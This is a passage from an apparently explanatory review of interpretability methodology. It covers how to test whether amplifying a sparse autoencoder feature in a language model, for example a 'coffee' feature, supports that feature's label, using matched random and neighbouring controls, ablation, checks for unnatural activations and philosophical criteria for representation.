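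Some random directions are more realistic than others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also built "random-difference" directions by pairing texts at random, taking the difference between the model's activations for the two texts in each pair, and averaging 30 of these differences. These directions vary in the same ways as real activations but have no concept in common.

The choice of baseline has affected conclusions in earlier work on GPT-2. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) compared directions by how much a push of a given length changed the model's predictions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) recounts a finding that an autoencoder's reconstruction errors changed predictions more than random errors of the same size. A later study compared the reconstruction errors with more realistic baselines and found that they were not unusually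 harmful.

Random features need to be screened too, since many will never be active on the prompts, and doubling an inactive feature does nothing. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) uses only control features that are active on the test data, and applies the same interventions to them. The candidate features that Shi and colleagues tested but didn't select would be suitable controls for their word clouds. If doubling many of those features also made "english" and "chinese" more frequent, the translation cloud would be weak evidence of what the chosen feature encodes.

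### What has to match

The same coefficient can change the model's activations by different amounts for the target feature and its controls, because decoder directions can differ in length. A coefficient of 10 might add a vector twice as long for one feature as for another. If researchers instead multiply each feature's existing activation, the size of the change also depends on how active the feature already was.

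Even vectors of equal length can turn the residual stream by different amounts. Let $s$ be the length of the added vector relative to the stream, and $c$ the cosine between the two. Then

$$\frac{\lVert x' \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert} = \sqrt{1 + 2sc + s^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos(x', x) = \frac{1 + sc}{\sqrt{1 + 2sc + s^2}}$$

A random direction is nearly always at right angles to the stream, so $c$ is about zero. With $s = 1$, it turns the stream by 45 degrees. A feature with $c = 0.5$ turns it by only 30 degrees and lengthens it more. This is why Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared their random directions with features by measured distortion as well as by coefficient. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoided the problem by fixing the angle $\theta$ and keeping the length constant:

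$$x' = \cos\theta\; x + \sin\theta\; \lVert x \rVert\, d_\perp$$

where $d_\perp$ is the part of the direction at right angles to the stream, scaled to length one.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that, at equal angles, the most responsive directions changed the model's predictions up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive ones. A control that barely changes the predictions will barely change the word counts either, so the target will easily show a larger effect. Researchers can therefore run a second set of controls, each at the strength that changes the next-token probabilities as much as the target does. They can also match controls on how coherent the text remains, as *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) does when testing whether suppressing particular features stops a model from leaking email addresses.

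Matching other directions to the target by size shows whether the model reacts more to the target than to them. For testing a label, it is more useful to match them by effect, which shows whether the target produces different words when the overall disturbance is the same.

The number of controls also matters. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes using five random directions of matched length, keeping them fixed across prompts, and subtracting their effect from that of the steering vector. Applied to a word count, with $\hat\delta_w$ as the shift in word $w$ and $K$ controls, this gives

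$$\text{specific shift} = \hat\delta_w(\text{target}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat\delta_w(\text{control}_k)$$

In that study, the average results barely depended on which of the five directions the researchers subtracted. But five controls are too few to show that a target differs from its controls, because a target that was no different would still have the largest shift one time in six. With 19 controls, that chance falls to one in 20.

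### Fewer line breaks and no more capital letters

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) used a random control in a test that counted line breaks. Some newer models have recurrent layers, which store information from earlier tokens in a matrix that each new token updates. Young trained autoencoders on these matrices, then looked for features in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-4B that were more active at sentence boundaries than elsewhere. Young then amplified the ten highest-scoring features in each of the layer's 32 heads (units that work in parallel) while the model continued 40 prompts.

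Amplifying sentence-boundary features produced fewer line breaks, although one might naively expect more. The dose in the table is a multiple of the features' average activation at sentence boundaries.

| Condition | Line breaks per 400 tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 16.8 | 14.8 to 18.9 |
| Boundary features, 2× | 12.7 | 10.1 to 15.5 |
| Boundary features, 5× | 11.2 | 8.6 to 13.9 |
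| Boundary features, 10× | 13.4 | 10.1 to 16.8 |
| Random control, 10× | 19.0 | 17.2 to 20.8 |

The random control raised the number of line breaks, whereas the boundary features lowered it. But the control's range overlaps with that of ordinary output, so it may have had no effect. Young emphasises the drop from 16.8 to 11.2 line breaks at 5×, a dose he chose after seeing the results. The drop remains significant after a correction for testing four doses, but there was no random control at 5×. The fairest comparison is at 10×, where the boundary features gave 13.4 line breaks and the control gave 19.0, with ranges that don't overlap.

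That is reasonable evidence that the effect depends on which features one amplifies. But the paper describes the control as a random feature from the same pool, whereas the main condition amplified ten features per head. The amplification may therefore have been equal per feature but not in total.

The drop in line breaks also shows why researchers need to predict the direction of a change. Someone who had predicted more line breaks would have to count the drop as a failure, but it would count as a success if they had predicted only that the number would change. Perhaps the features are most active at sentence endings inside a paragraph, so amplifying them favours another sentence over a new paragraph. That would explain the drop, but Young's test wasn't designed to check it.

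Young then tried the same method on proper nouns, using a single head in layer 12. The share of capitalised words barely changed, from 8.62% to 8.52%, probably because the autoencoder had no suitable feature. Even the best candidates were hardly more active on proper nouns than on other words, and the difference was about a tenth of that for sentence boundaries. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether amplifying a real proper-noun feature would produce more names. Researchers can avoid such uninformative tests by first checking that the candidate responds to its supposed concept.

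### Five coffee features in one layer

Neighbouring features are harder to rule out than random ones. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined publicly available autoencoders for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They found more than 150 features with labels that mention coffee, including five in layer 18. Three of the five were labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", "references to cafés and coffee culture", and "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee".

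To test whether the labels distinguished the five features, the researchers wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture and "Pinot Noir" for wine and coffee, and measured how strongly each feature responded to each list. For two of the five lists, the strongest response came from the feature with the matching label. Guessing would get one right on average. Ten terms per list is a small sample, but the labels were a poor guide to which feature would respond.

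Counting the word "coffee" couldn't distinguish between these labels either, because all five predict it. A useful word list needs words for which the labels predict different counts. If the café label is right, amplifying that feature should produce more words about places and music than amplifying the general coffee feature does.

Another feature, in layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Amplifying this feature might well make the model write "coffee" more often, and counting only coffee-related words would then support the wrong label. Counting "coffin" and "coffer" as well would expose the mistake. A feature labelled "Morocco" similarly responded to "morsel" and "morals".

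Features that an autoencoder has split from one broad concept can have similar effects when amplified. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered Gemma-2-2B with the 100 features that scored highest for a task. They then kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of these partly random sets steered better than the original 100. Including features close to the top-ranked ones also helped, though usually by only one or two percentage points. This suggests that the highest-scoring feature for a concept isn't the only one that can promote it, but it doesn't show that any two neighbouring features are interchangeable, because many features were amplified at once.

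Cosine similarity won't necessarily find every rival. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can't single out one steering vector. For small pushes, the change in the logits is approximately $\alpha J v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $J$ is a matrix describing how the logits respond to the residual stream. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect on the logits, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then

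$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and the two vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, even if they point in quite different directions.

Their experiments support this less strongly than the algebra might suggest. In two models and for five traits such as politeness, adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector made little difference to the trait scores. But the original vector was still fully present, so this mainly shows that the random vector had little effect. They also derived pairs of vectors by two different methods and compared them. The two sentiment vectors in Llama had nearly the same effect, although their cosine of −0.54 means they point partly in opposite directions. Both vectors may have changed the output in the same way, or neither may have changed it much. Comparing each with unsteered output would distinguish these cases.

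To be safe, researchers can pick rival features both by the cosine between their decoder directions and the tested feature's, and by which ones most directly promote the words on the list.

### When any push might do

Ronge and colleagues also found that steering could be fragile. Given the opening "My favorite sport is", Llama normally continued with baseball. When they amplified a tennis feature with a coefficient of 1, it wrote about soccer and basketball, and it wrote about tennis only at 2. With a feature for the effects of coffee on health amplified, the model named coffee as its favourite drink at 5 but hot tea at 6 and 8. Amplifying a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and the example was still a robin at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10.

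These examples don't show how common such failures are, since the researchers were looking for problems and show one continuation per condition. If soccer was already nearly as likely as baseball, almost any small change to the model's activations could have switched the answer to soccer. Amplifying 20 random directions on the same prompt would test this. If many of them also produced soccer, the switch would not be evidence about what the tennis feature encodes.

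The prompts also make some of the successes weak evidence. When the opening is "My favorite drink is", the model will almost certainly name a drink, so a feature that only disturbs its usual choice could produce "coffee" by chance. The evidence is better for a feature labelled as marking hypothetical statements. Amplifying it filled the model's answer with "would have" even when the prompt was about photosynthesis. That question doesn't call for hypotheticals, so the prompt probably doesn't explain the change. Amplifying a feature for lists turned the answer to the same prompt into a labelled list.

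Even with unrelated prompts, the words could come from the model's general tendencies. A disturbed model might produce stock phrases or switch to a list whichever direction it is pushed in, so researchers should also run the controls on the unrelated prompts. Words that become more frequent when many unrelated features are amplified are probably signs of disturbance, and researchers can remove them from the list of words credited to the target.

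### Do trained features beat random ones?

The doubts about controls apply to autoencoders as a whole. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary autoencoders alongside versions in which some parts had to stay random. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this version's labels predicted activations almost as accurately as the ordinary one's (0.87 compared with 0.90), and it did slightly better at editing facts by changing features (0.73 compared with 0.72).

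The almost random directions that seem to work as well as learned ones could still change a lot during training. A direction can meet the 0.8 cosine limit and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept's true direction, whereas a truly random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers kept the decoder directions completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learned directions do seem to matter for changing what the model writes.

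The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that training made a larger difference when researchers used five features, rather than one, to detect a concept. It also notes that the editing scores are informative only in layer 12, because the trained and random versions all scored near 0.5 in the other two layers tested. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. They did not amplify single features and count words, so their results don't show that a random direction would produce words about coffee.

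A measure needs checking against random directions before anyone relies on it, and studies have found measures that fail this check. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes using an autoencoder to detect the effects of fine-tuning, then replacing its features with random directions. The effects were just as clear with random directions, so detecting them was not evidence about the features. Young reports a "selectivity" score that averaged above 0.99 for trained features when compared with random ones, but found that any random update of the same size would score as highly.

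There is also evidence in favour of trained features, from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiments and from Young's. Young replaced one of the model's own memory updates with either a trained feature or a random one at the same coefficient. In the main layer of a small Qwen model, the model's predictions typically changed by 0.40 with a trained feature and by 2.02 with a random one. In a larger Qwen model, though, trained features did no better than deleting the update.

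The feature being tested may also appear in only one autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. If a second autoencoder has a similar feature, and amplifying it makes the same words more frequent, the result is less likely to be an accident of training.

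### A worked design

Suppose researchers want to test the layer-18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". Before generating any text, they write three word lists: coffee words, such as "espresso" and "latte"; words that neighbouring features might make more likely, such as "tea", "wine" and "café"; and words that only share the letters "coff", such as "coffin". They choose 40 prompts unrelated to drinks.

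The model answers each prompt once under each of 44 conditions:

- ordinary output
- the target feature
- its four nearest neighbours by cosine similarity
- 19 unrelated features that are active about as often and as strongly as the target
- 19 random directions

The researchers amplify the target direction as strongly as they can while the text stays as varied and coherent as usual. They don't use the word lists to choose this strength. In all the other amplified conditions, they turn the residual stream by the same angle. If a control changes the next-token probabilities much less than the target does, they run it again at a strength that changes them as much as the target does.

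One person then replaces the condition names with codes. Another removes broken replies and counts the listed words without knowing what the codes stand for. Even if the counting is automatic, somebody has to decide whether "Java" means coffee or a programming language, and whether a repetitive reply is too broken to include. Knowing which replies came from the target could influence those decisions.

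The results in the table are invented. Each count is the number of replies, out of 40, that contain at least one word from the given list. For each group of controls, the table gives the highest count that any member reached.

| Condition | Coffee words | Tea, wine and café words | Words with "coff" but not coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Target feature | 26 | 9 | 0 |
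| Nearest neighbours | 21 | 14 | 0 |
| Unrelated features | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Random directions | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The target feature produced more of the counted words than any of the 19 unrelated features or 19 random directions, so the size of the push or a general reaction to disturbance is unlikely to explain the result. The prompts didn't mention drinks, and the feature didn't promote "coffin".

The neighbour with 21 replies is a more serious alternative. Suppose nine prompts produced coffee words only with the target and four only with that neighbour. If the two features were equally effective, a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time. The test therefore supports the claim that the target promotes coffee words, but not that it does so better than its neighbour. The neighbour produced more words about tea, wine and cafés, which suggests a broader meaning. To check that,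 the researchers would need more prompts and a new list of words for which the two labels imply opposite results.

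## What do the shifted words establish about what the feature encodes?

In the invented coffee test, the target feature produced far more coffee words than any unrelated feature or random direction. To get from that count to "this feature encodes coffee", researchers rely on four premises:

1. Amplification changed only this feature.
2. The coffee words became more frequent because of that change.
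3. Those words indicate the concept of coffee.
4. What a feature promotes when researchers force it is what it encodes in normal use.

Any of these can be false even if the count is accurate.

### Side effects of a single push

Amplification never changes only one feature. If another feature's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the amplified one, adding a vector of length 10 along the amplified direction also moves the residual stream by 3 along the other. Khan and colleagues think this is why features with close neighbours were easier to steer.

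The change then spreads through later layers. For a small push of size $\alpha$, the activation of a later feature $j$ changes by about

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\,(g_j \cdot d_f)$$

where the vector $g_j$ describes how feature $j$ responds to small changes in the stream. Only later features whose $g_j$ is at right angles to $d_f$ stay put. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* measures the spread by counting how many features in a fixed later panel change by more than 0.05. It divides that count by the size of the change in the logits, so that a feature doesn't look messy just because it has a strong effect.

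Researchers can still learn what a feature encodes when amplifying it changes other parts of the model. If amplifying a coffee feature activates a later feature for espresso, that activation is part of how the model turns the coffee feature into words. Amplification undermines the test when it also alters unrelated information in the same vector.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives the example of a language model that prefers "waves" to "wave" after "The man with the children". Researchers remove the model's information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. But if the removal also garbled the model's information about the sentence's structure, that could explain the result just as well.

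Harding's remedy is to train small classifiers, called probes, to predict other properties from the activations, and to check that their predictions barely change after the intervention. Since any intervention will disturb something, she suggests comparing its effect with the effect of random changes of the same size. For the coffee feature, researchers could check whether probes for the text's language, tone and grammar still make the same predictions after the feature is amplified.

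Side effects also appear in the finished text. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) wanted to use steered texts to study how traits such as civility affect readers. They warn that steering is rarely "surgical" and may also change correlated traits. They adjust for those changes statistically, using a numerical summary of each text. A detailed summary also captures the trait they meant to change, so they remove that trait from the summary first. A researcher testing a label can more simply search the whole vocabulary for changes the label doesn't explain.

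### From the push to the words, and from the words to a concept

The second premise has the strongest support. Researchers decide when to amplify the feature, so if they compare enough matched prompts with and without amplification, they can attribute a reliable rise in coffee words to the amplification. Matched controls show whether the rise depends on the feature's direction or only on the size of the change to the model's activations. Some of the rise may come from feedback, in which coffee words already generated make later ones more likely. This is still an effect of the amplification, but it makes the feature's effect at any one position look larger than it is.

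Inferring a concept from the words is harder, because one list of words can fit several labels. Harding gives an example, which she credits to a referee, of a model that predicts the verb after "the man with the children" and gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If researchers remove the information about singular and plural, the model should give each verb about 50%. If it instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the output has changed completely, but the model still encodes that the subject is singular.

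Suppose researchers amplify a feature labelled "plural subject" and "are" becomes more frequent. Amplifying a present-tense feature would do that too, but the two features should affect other verb forms differently. Amplifying a plural feature should make "are" and "were" more frequent and "is" and "was" less frequent. Amplifying a present-tense feature should make "is" and "are" more frequent and "was" and "were" less frequent.

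The best way to address doubts about the third premise is to choose words in advance that should shift differently depending on whether the label or a rival label is correct. This works well for verb forms, fairly well for coffee, and badly for concepts such as lying, which have few distinctive words.

### States the model never reaches

The fourth premise is the weakest. Anthropic clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activation, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiply features by up to 15. No ordinary text puts the model into such a state, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works.

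Grant and colleagues found that even mild interventions produce unnatural activations. They tested three common methods, including one that only replaces a layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, without amplifying anything. With all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

They call such a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. To show how this can happen, they built a circuit with three units. An input belongs to class A if the units' total is above zero, and otherwise to class B. They then took the difference between the average A input and the average B input, and added it to each B input.

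| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention makes both altered inputs count as A, but through different units. The first does so through unit 3, which no natural input activates, and the second through unit 1, as a natural A input does. The same vector can therefore work through the normal mechanism in one context and an artificial one in another, and a pooled word count would mix the two.

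In an extended version of the circuit, the first altered input counted as A in some contexts and as a third class, C, in others, even though those other contexts would not have produced C by themselves. An intervention that seems to work as intended on one set of prompts may therefore have unintended effects on another.

#### How common are hidden pathways?

A toy circuit can't show how often this happens in language models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) investigated this by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as usual, but an intervention could turn them on by pushing the model's activations to unusual values. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see exactly which interventions had depended on them. The models had to choose between two answers, such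 as "he" and "she".

Keeping steered activations close to natural ones does not guarantee that the steering works through a normal mechanism. In the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations, by two standard measures of distance, than those that succeeded through the normal mechanism.

The problem was worse when Liu and Chen searched for an intervention that works. They trained a direction to produce the desired pronoun, and 81–100% of its successes went through the planted pathways, except where they had designed the pathways to keep every unit within its natural range. Shi and colleagues chose a feature because amplifying it gave the best result, which is a much weaker search but carries some of the same risk.

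Results from unmodified models are more reassuring. Liu and Chen reran successful interventions while holding each later unit within its range in natural runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for the answer largely disappeared, the intervention had relied on abnormal activity. This happened in at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods and at most 0.2% with difference-in-means vectors, which they added at up to five times their natural length.

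The check caught 80–94% of the cases that depended on planted pathways when units were outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. Amplifying a coffee feature during instructions for changing a tyre could easily create such a combination. The feature's activation may be ordinary for a café review, and the rest of the vector ordinary for tyre instructions, even if the two never normally occur together. Liu and Chen did not test autoencoder features or long replies.

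The best defence of strong amplification is to make a weaker claim about what it shows. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on what researchers claim. If they claim only that a direction can control the output, it doesn't matter much how amplifying it produces the effect.

### Five claims of increasing strength

"The feature encodes coffee" can stand for several claims, and each stronger one needs evidence that the weaker ones don't.

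| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The direction can promote these words | A rise that holds across prompts |
| It promotes them more than comparable directions do | Matched controls, including neighbouring features |
| It does so at natural activation levels | Amplification within the feature's usual range, in texts where it is already active |
| The model relies on it to produce them | Ablation on prompts that normally lead to these words |
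| The feature means this and nothing else | Activating texts from the whole range, tests of rival labels, and correct predictions on new prompts |

A word count without controls supports only the claim that the direction can promote the words. That is enough for someone who just wants a model to talk about coffee. The coffee test supports a stronger claim, but because the coffee feature has a close neighbour, the test does not settle how it compares with similar features.

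To test what a feature does at natural levels, researchers can record its activation over a large body of ordinary text and never amplify it above the highest value they found. Doubling the activation is milder than clamping it at ten times that maximum, but it can still exceed the maximum. If the maximum is 12, doubling an activation of 4 gives 8, which is within the natural range, but doubling an activation of 8 gives 16, which is above it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that a feature can promote one style of writing at moderate strength and another when amplified further, so results from strong amplification may not hold within the natural range.

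Researchers can guard against a label that merely describes the first results by using it to predict the results on new prompts. They should also predict where amplification will have little effect. If they expect word counts to rise on every prompt, it is hard to tell whether the feature encodes the labeled concept or just promotes one word regardless of context.

### Adding a feature and taking it away

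Amplification tests sufficiency, that is, whether more of the feature is enough to produce the words in a given model on given prompts. It can't show necessity, which would mean that the model needs the feature to produce them. For that, researchers use the opposite intervention, ablation, which removes the feature's contribution:

$$x' = x - z_f\,d_f$$

Ablating a feature multiplies its activation by zero, so it has no effect where the feature is inactive. Researchers therefore have to ablate a coffee feature on prompts about cafés or breakfast, where the model would normally mention coffee, and check whether it mentions coffee less often.

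In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave Gemma-2-2B 100 prompts that require an intermediate step. For example, to complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model must get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. For 97 of the prompts, their automated method found a group of features for the intermediate step. Setting these features to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly.

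Two opposite interventions that have opposite effects are better evidence than either one alone, and doubling a feature's activation stays closer to natural values than clamping it at ten times its maximum. However, the result concerns groups of features, and these came from transcoders, which are related to autoencoders but imitate one layer's computation. The Texas features raised the probability of "Austin", so a researcher who counted only the word "Texas" could have missed what they do.

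The two interventions can disagree, and the pattern helps to interpret the result.

| | Ablation makes the words rarer | Ablation makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Amplification makes them more frequent** | The feature promotes the words, and the model uses it on these prompts | The feature can promote the words, but the model doesn't need it here |
| **Amplification makes no difference** | The model needs the feature, but more of it adds nothing, or it works only together with others | No sign that the feature promotes the words, though it may still detect the concept |

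Even if a model can produce coffee words without a particular feature, it may still use that feature when it is present. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this with a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike happen at once. Either was enough to destroy the house, so preventing one would not have saved it, but both were causes. Two coffee features could likewise each be enough to produce coffee words. Researchers can test this by ablating each feature separately and then both together. If only the joint ablation makes coffee words rarer, the model may have been using both features.

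A drop in coffee words after ablation can also be misleading, because removing a feature may damage the text in general and make coffee words rarer along with everything else. Harding therefore requires the output to get worse "in an expected way". Ablating a coffee feature should make coffee words rarer in replies about breakfast without disturbing the grammar or changing replies about tyres.

### Labels that cover only part of a concept

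A feature can pass both tests and still have a label that is too broad, because autoencoders don't always divide concepts as people do. In *feature splitting*, a single concept is spread over several features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports one feature in Gemma-2-2B for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those with a capital "L". "Starts with L" would be too broad a label for either. Counting words after converting all text to lower case could not reveal the mistake.

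*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. A feature seems to stand for a general concept but fails to activate on certain examples because a more specific feature represents the concept there instead. The sparsity penalty in training makes this more likely. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one. Representing the word "short" with a separate feature for each direction takes two activations of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives an equally good reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower.

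Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on artificial data with four known features. It recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped activating whenever the specific feature was present, and the latent for the specific feature combined the general feature's direction with its own.

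They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 in layer 3 activates on most tokens that start with "S", but not on "short", where feature 1085 activates instead. Feature 1085's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with "starts with S", about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much.

Ablation confirmed that the model depended on that contribution. When the model was asked for the first letter of "short", removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect of any feature. When the "starts with S" part was first taken out of the feature's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of published ones.

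Counting words can miss a gap in a feature's activations. In the artificial data, the general feature kept the correct decoder direction and only its activations had a gap. Amplification uses the decoder direction, so it could promote every example of the concept, including the ones the feature never activates on. The count would then appear to fully support a label that fails on real text. To find the gap, researchers would have to examine the feature's activations and look for examples where it should activate but doesn't.

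A partial label can still be useful, which is the best reply to both problems. A researcher who writes "most words starting with S" claims less and is probably right. No finite set of tests can fully establish that a feature encodes "this and nothing else," but researchers can rule out specific alternatives one at a time.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding applies philosophical work on representation to neural networks and proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry *information* about the property, the system must *use* that information for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to *misrepresent* the property.

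A lexical shift doesn't show whether the feature carries information about the topic of the shifted words. Researchers could make a model write "coffee" more often by adding the unembedding vector for "coffee" to the residual stream, even if that direction carried no information about coffee in ordinary text. To test for information, Harding trains a probe to predict a property and checks whether it succeeds on new inputs. For a feature, the texts that activate it can provide similar evidence.

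The shift in words is only partial evidence that the model uses the information the feature carries. Harding tests for use with a form of ablation that reduces the information about one property and leaves the rest alone. She also describes an intervention that pushes the activations towards a chosen value of the property, which is closer to amplification. Amplifying the coffee feature would count as this kind of intervention only if it moved the output of every good probe for coffee towards coffee and left the outputs of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. Few amplification studies check either condition.

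*Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes a level between information and use, where information is in a form that the rest of the system could use. A lexical shift fits this level quite well, since it shows that later layers respond to the direction when it is amplified, but not that they do so in normal operation.

To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, researchers would correct only that error and see whether the classification improved. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a small network and finds a case where an internal error helps explain a wrong output.

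Raising the frequency of a word can't test whether a feature misrepresents its input, because there is no error to correct. Ronge and colleagues found that a supposed coffee feature also responds to "coffin". If the feature stood for coffee, that response would be an error, and suppressing the feature should help the model write about funerals. In their example, suppressing it only made the model switch from "coffin" to "casket". That fits a feature for the letters "coff", for which responding to "coffin" is correct.

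Not everyone accepts the third criterion. Yetman argues that a representation can succeed without being fully accurate, since a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right will serve a driver who uses only highways. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats misrepresentation as redundant for its own purposes, though it adds other requirements for beliefs, such as coherence.

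Yetman holds that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He concludes that the features Anthropic amplified in Claude, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature, appear to meet all four conditions.

The activating texts are good evidence that the feature carries information about the bridge, but the amplification results are weaker evidence for the other conditions than Yetman suggests. He points out that someone who uses a map only to soak up spilled milk isn't using the information on it. Similarly, clamping a feature at ten times its maximum shows that it can make the model talk about the bridge, but not that it does so when the model writes about San Francisco normally. Ablating the feature on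 such prompts would test this more directly.

### How much should a shift change one's mind?

A shift in word counts is weaker evidence for a feature's label if wrong labels often predict such shifts correctly too. Suppose researchers have 200 labelled features and half the labels are correct. A basic test finds the predicted shift for 70% of the correct labels and 35% of the wrong ones, so 70 correct and 35 wrong labels pass. A label that passes therefore has a 67% chance of being correct (70 out of 105).

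If matched controls cut the share of wrong labels that pass to 5%, the same 70 correct labels pass but only five wrong ones do, so confidence in a label that passes rises to 93%. All these figures are invented.

| | Basic test | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels that show the shift | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong labels that show it | 35% | 5% |
| Confidence after a shift | 67% | 93% |
| Confidence after no shift | 32% | 24% |

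How much a shift establishes also depends on how likely the label was to be correct before the test. If only one label in ten is correct, a shift in the basic test raises confidence in the label to just 18%, and a shift in the controlled test raises it to 61%. Researchers who search thousands of features for one that seems to fit a concept may well be starting from similar odds.

A label can also be wrong in very different ways. Controls may rule out nearly all labels unrelated to the feature but few near misses. If the only serious rival to "coffee" is "hot drinks", and a hot-drinks feature would pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the probability of "coffee" only from 50% to 54%. Repeating the test on similar prompts won't help much, because a hot-drinks feature that passed once will probably pass again. A different kind of evidence would help more, such as a word list for which the two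 labels imply different results.

A null result is evidence against a label. In the basic test, 30 correct and 65 wrong labels fail, so a label that fails has a 32% chance of being correct, and a failure is about as informative as a pass. With controls, a label that fails has a 24% chance of being correct and one that passes has a 93% chance, so a failure is much less informative than a pass. If the controls also rejected some correct labels, so that only 50% of correct labels passed, a label that failed would have a 34% chance of being correct.

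For many features, even 50% is probably too high an estimate of how often correct labels produce a shift, because a feature can detect a concept without promoting its words, as Arad and colleagues showed. If 20% of correct labels and 5% of wrong ones produced a shift, finding no shift would lower confidence in a label from 50% to 46%, while finding one would raise it to 80%.

Chalnev and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with the decoder direction of an autoencoder feature for London, and the model never mentioned London, even at high strengths. When they steered with a different vector, designed to make the London feature more active in the generated text, the model readily wrote about London. The feature's label may therefore have been right, even though its decoder direction was a poor way to make the model write about London.
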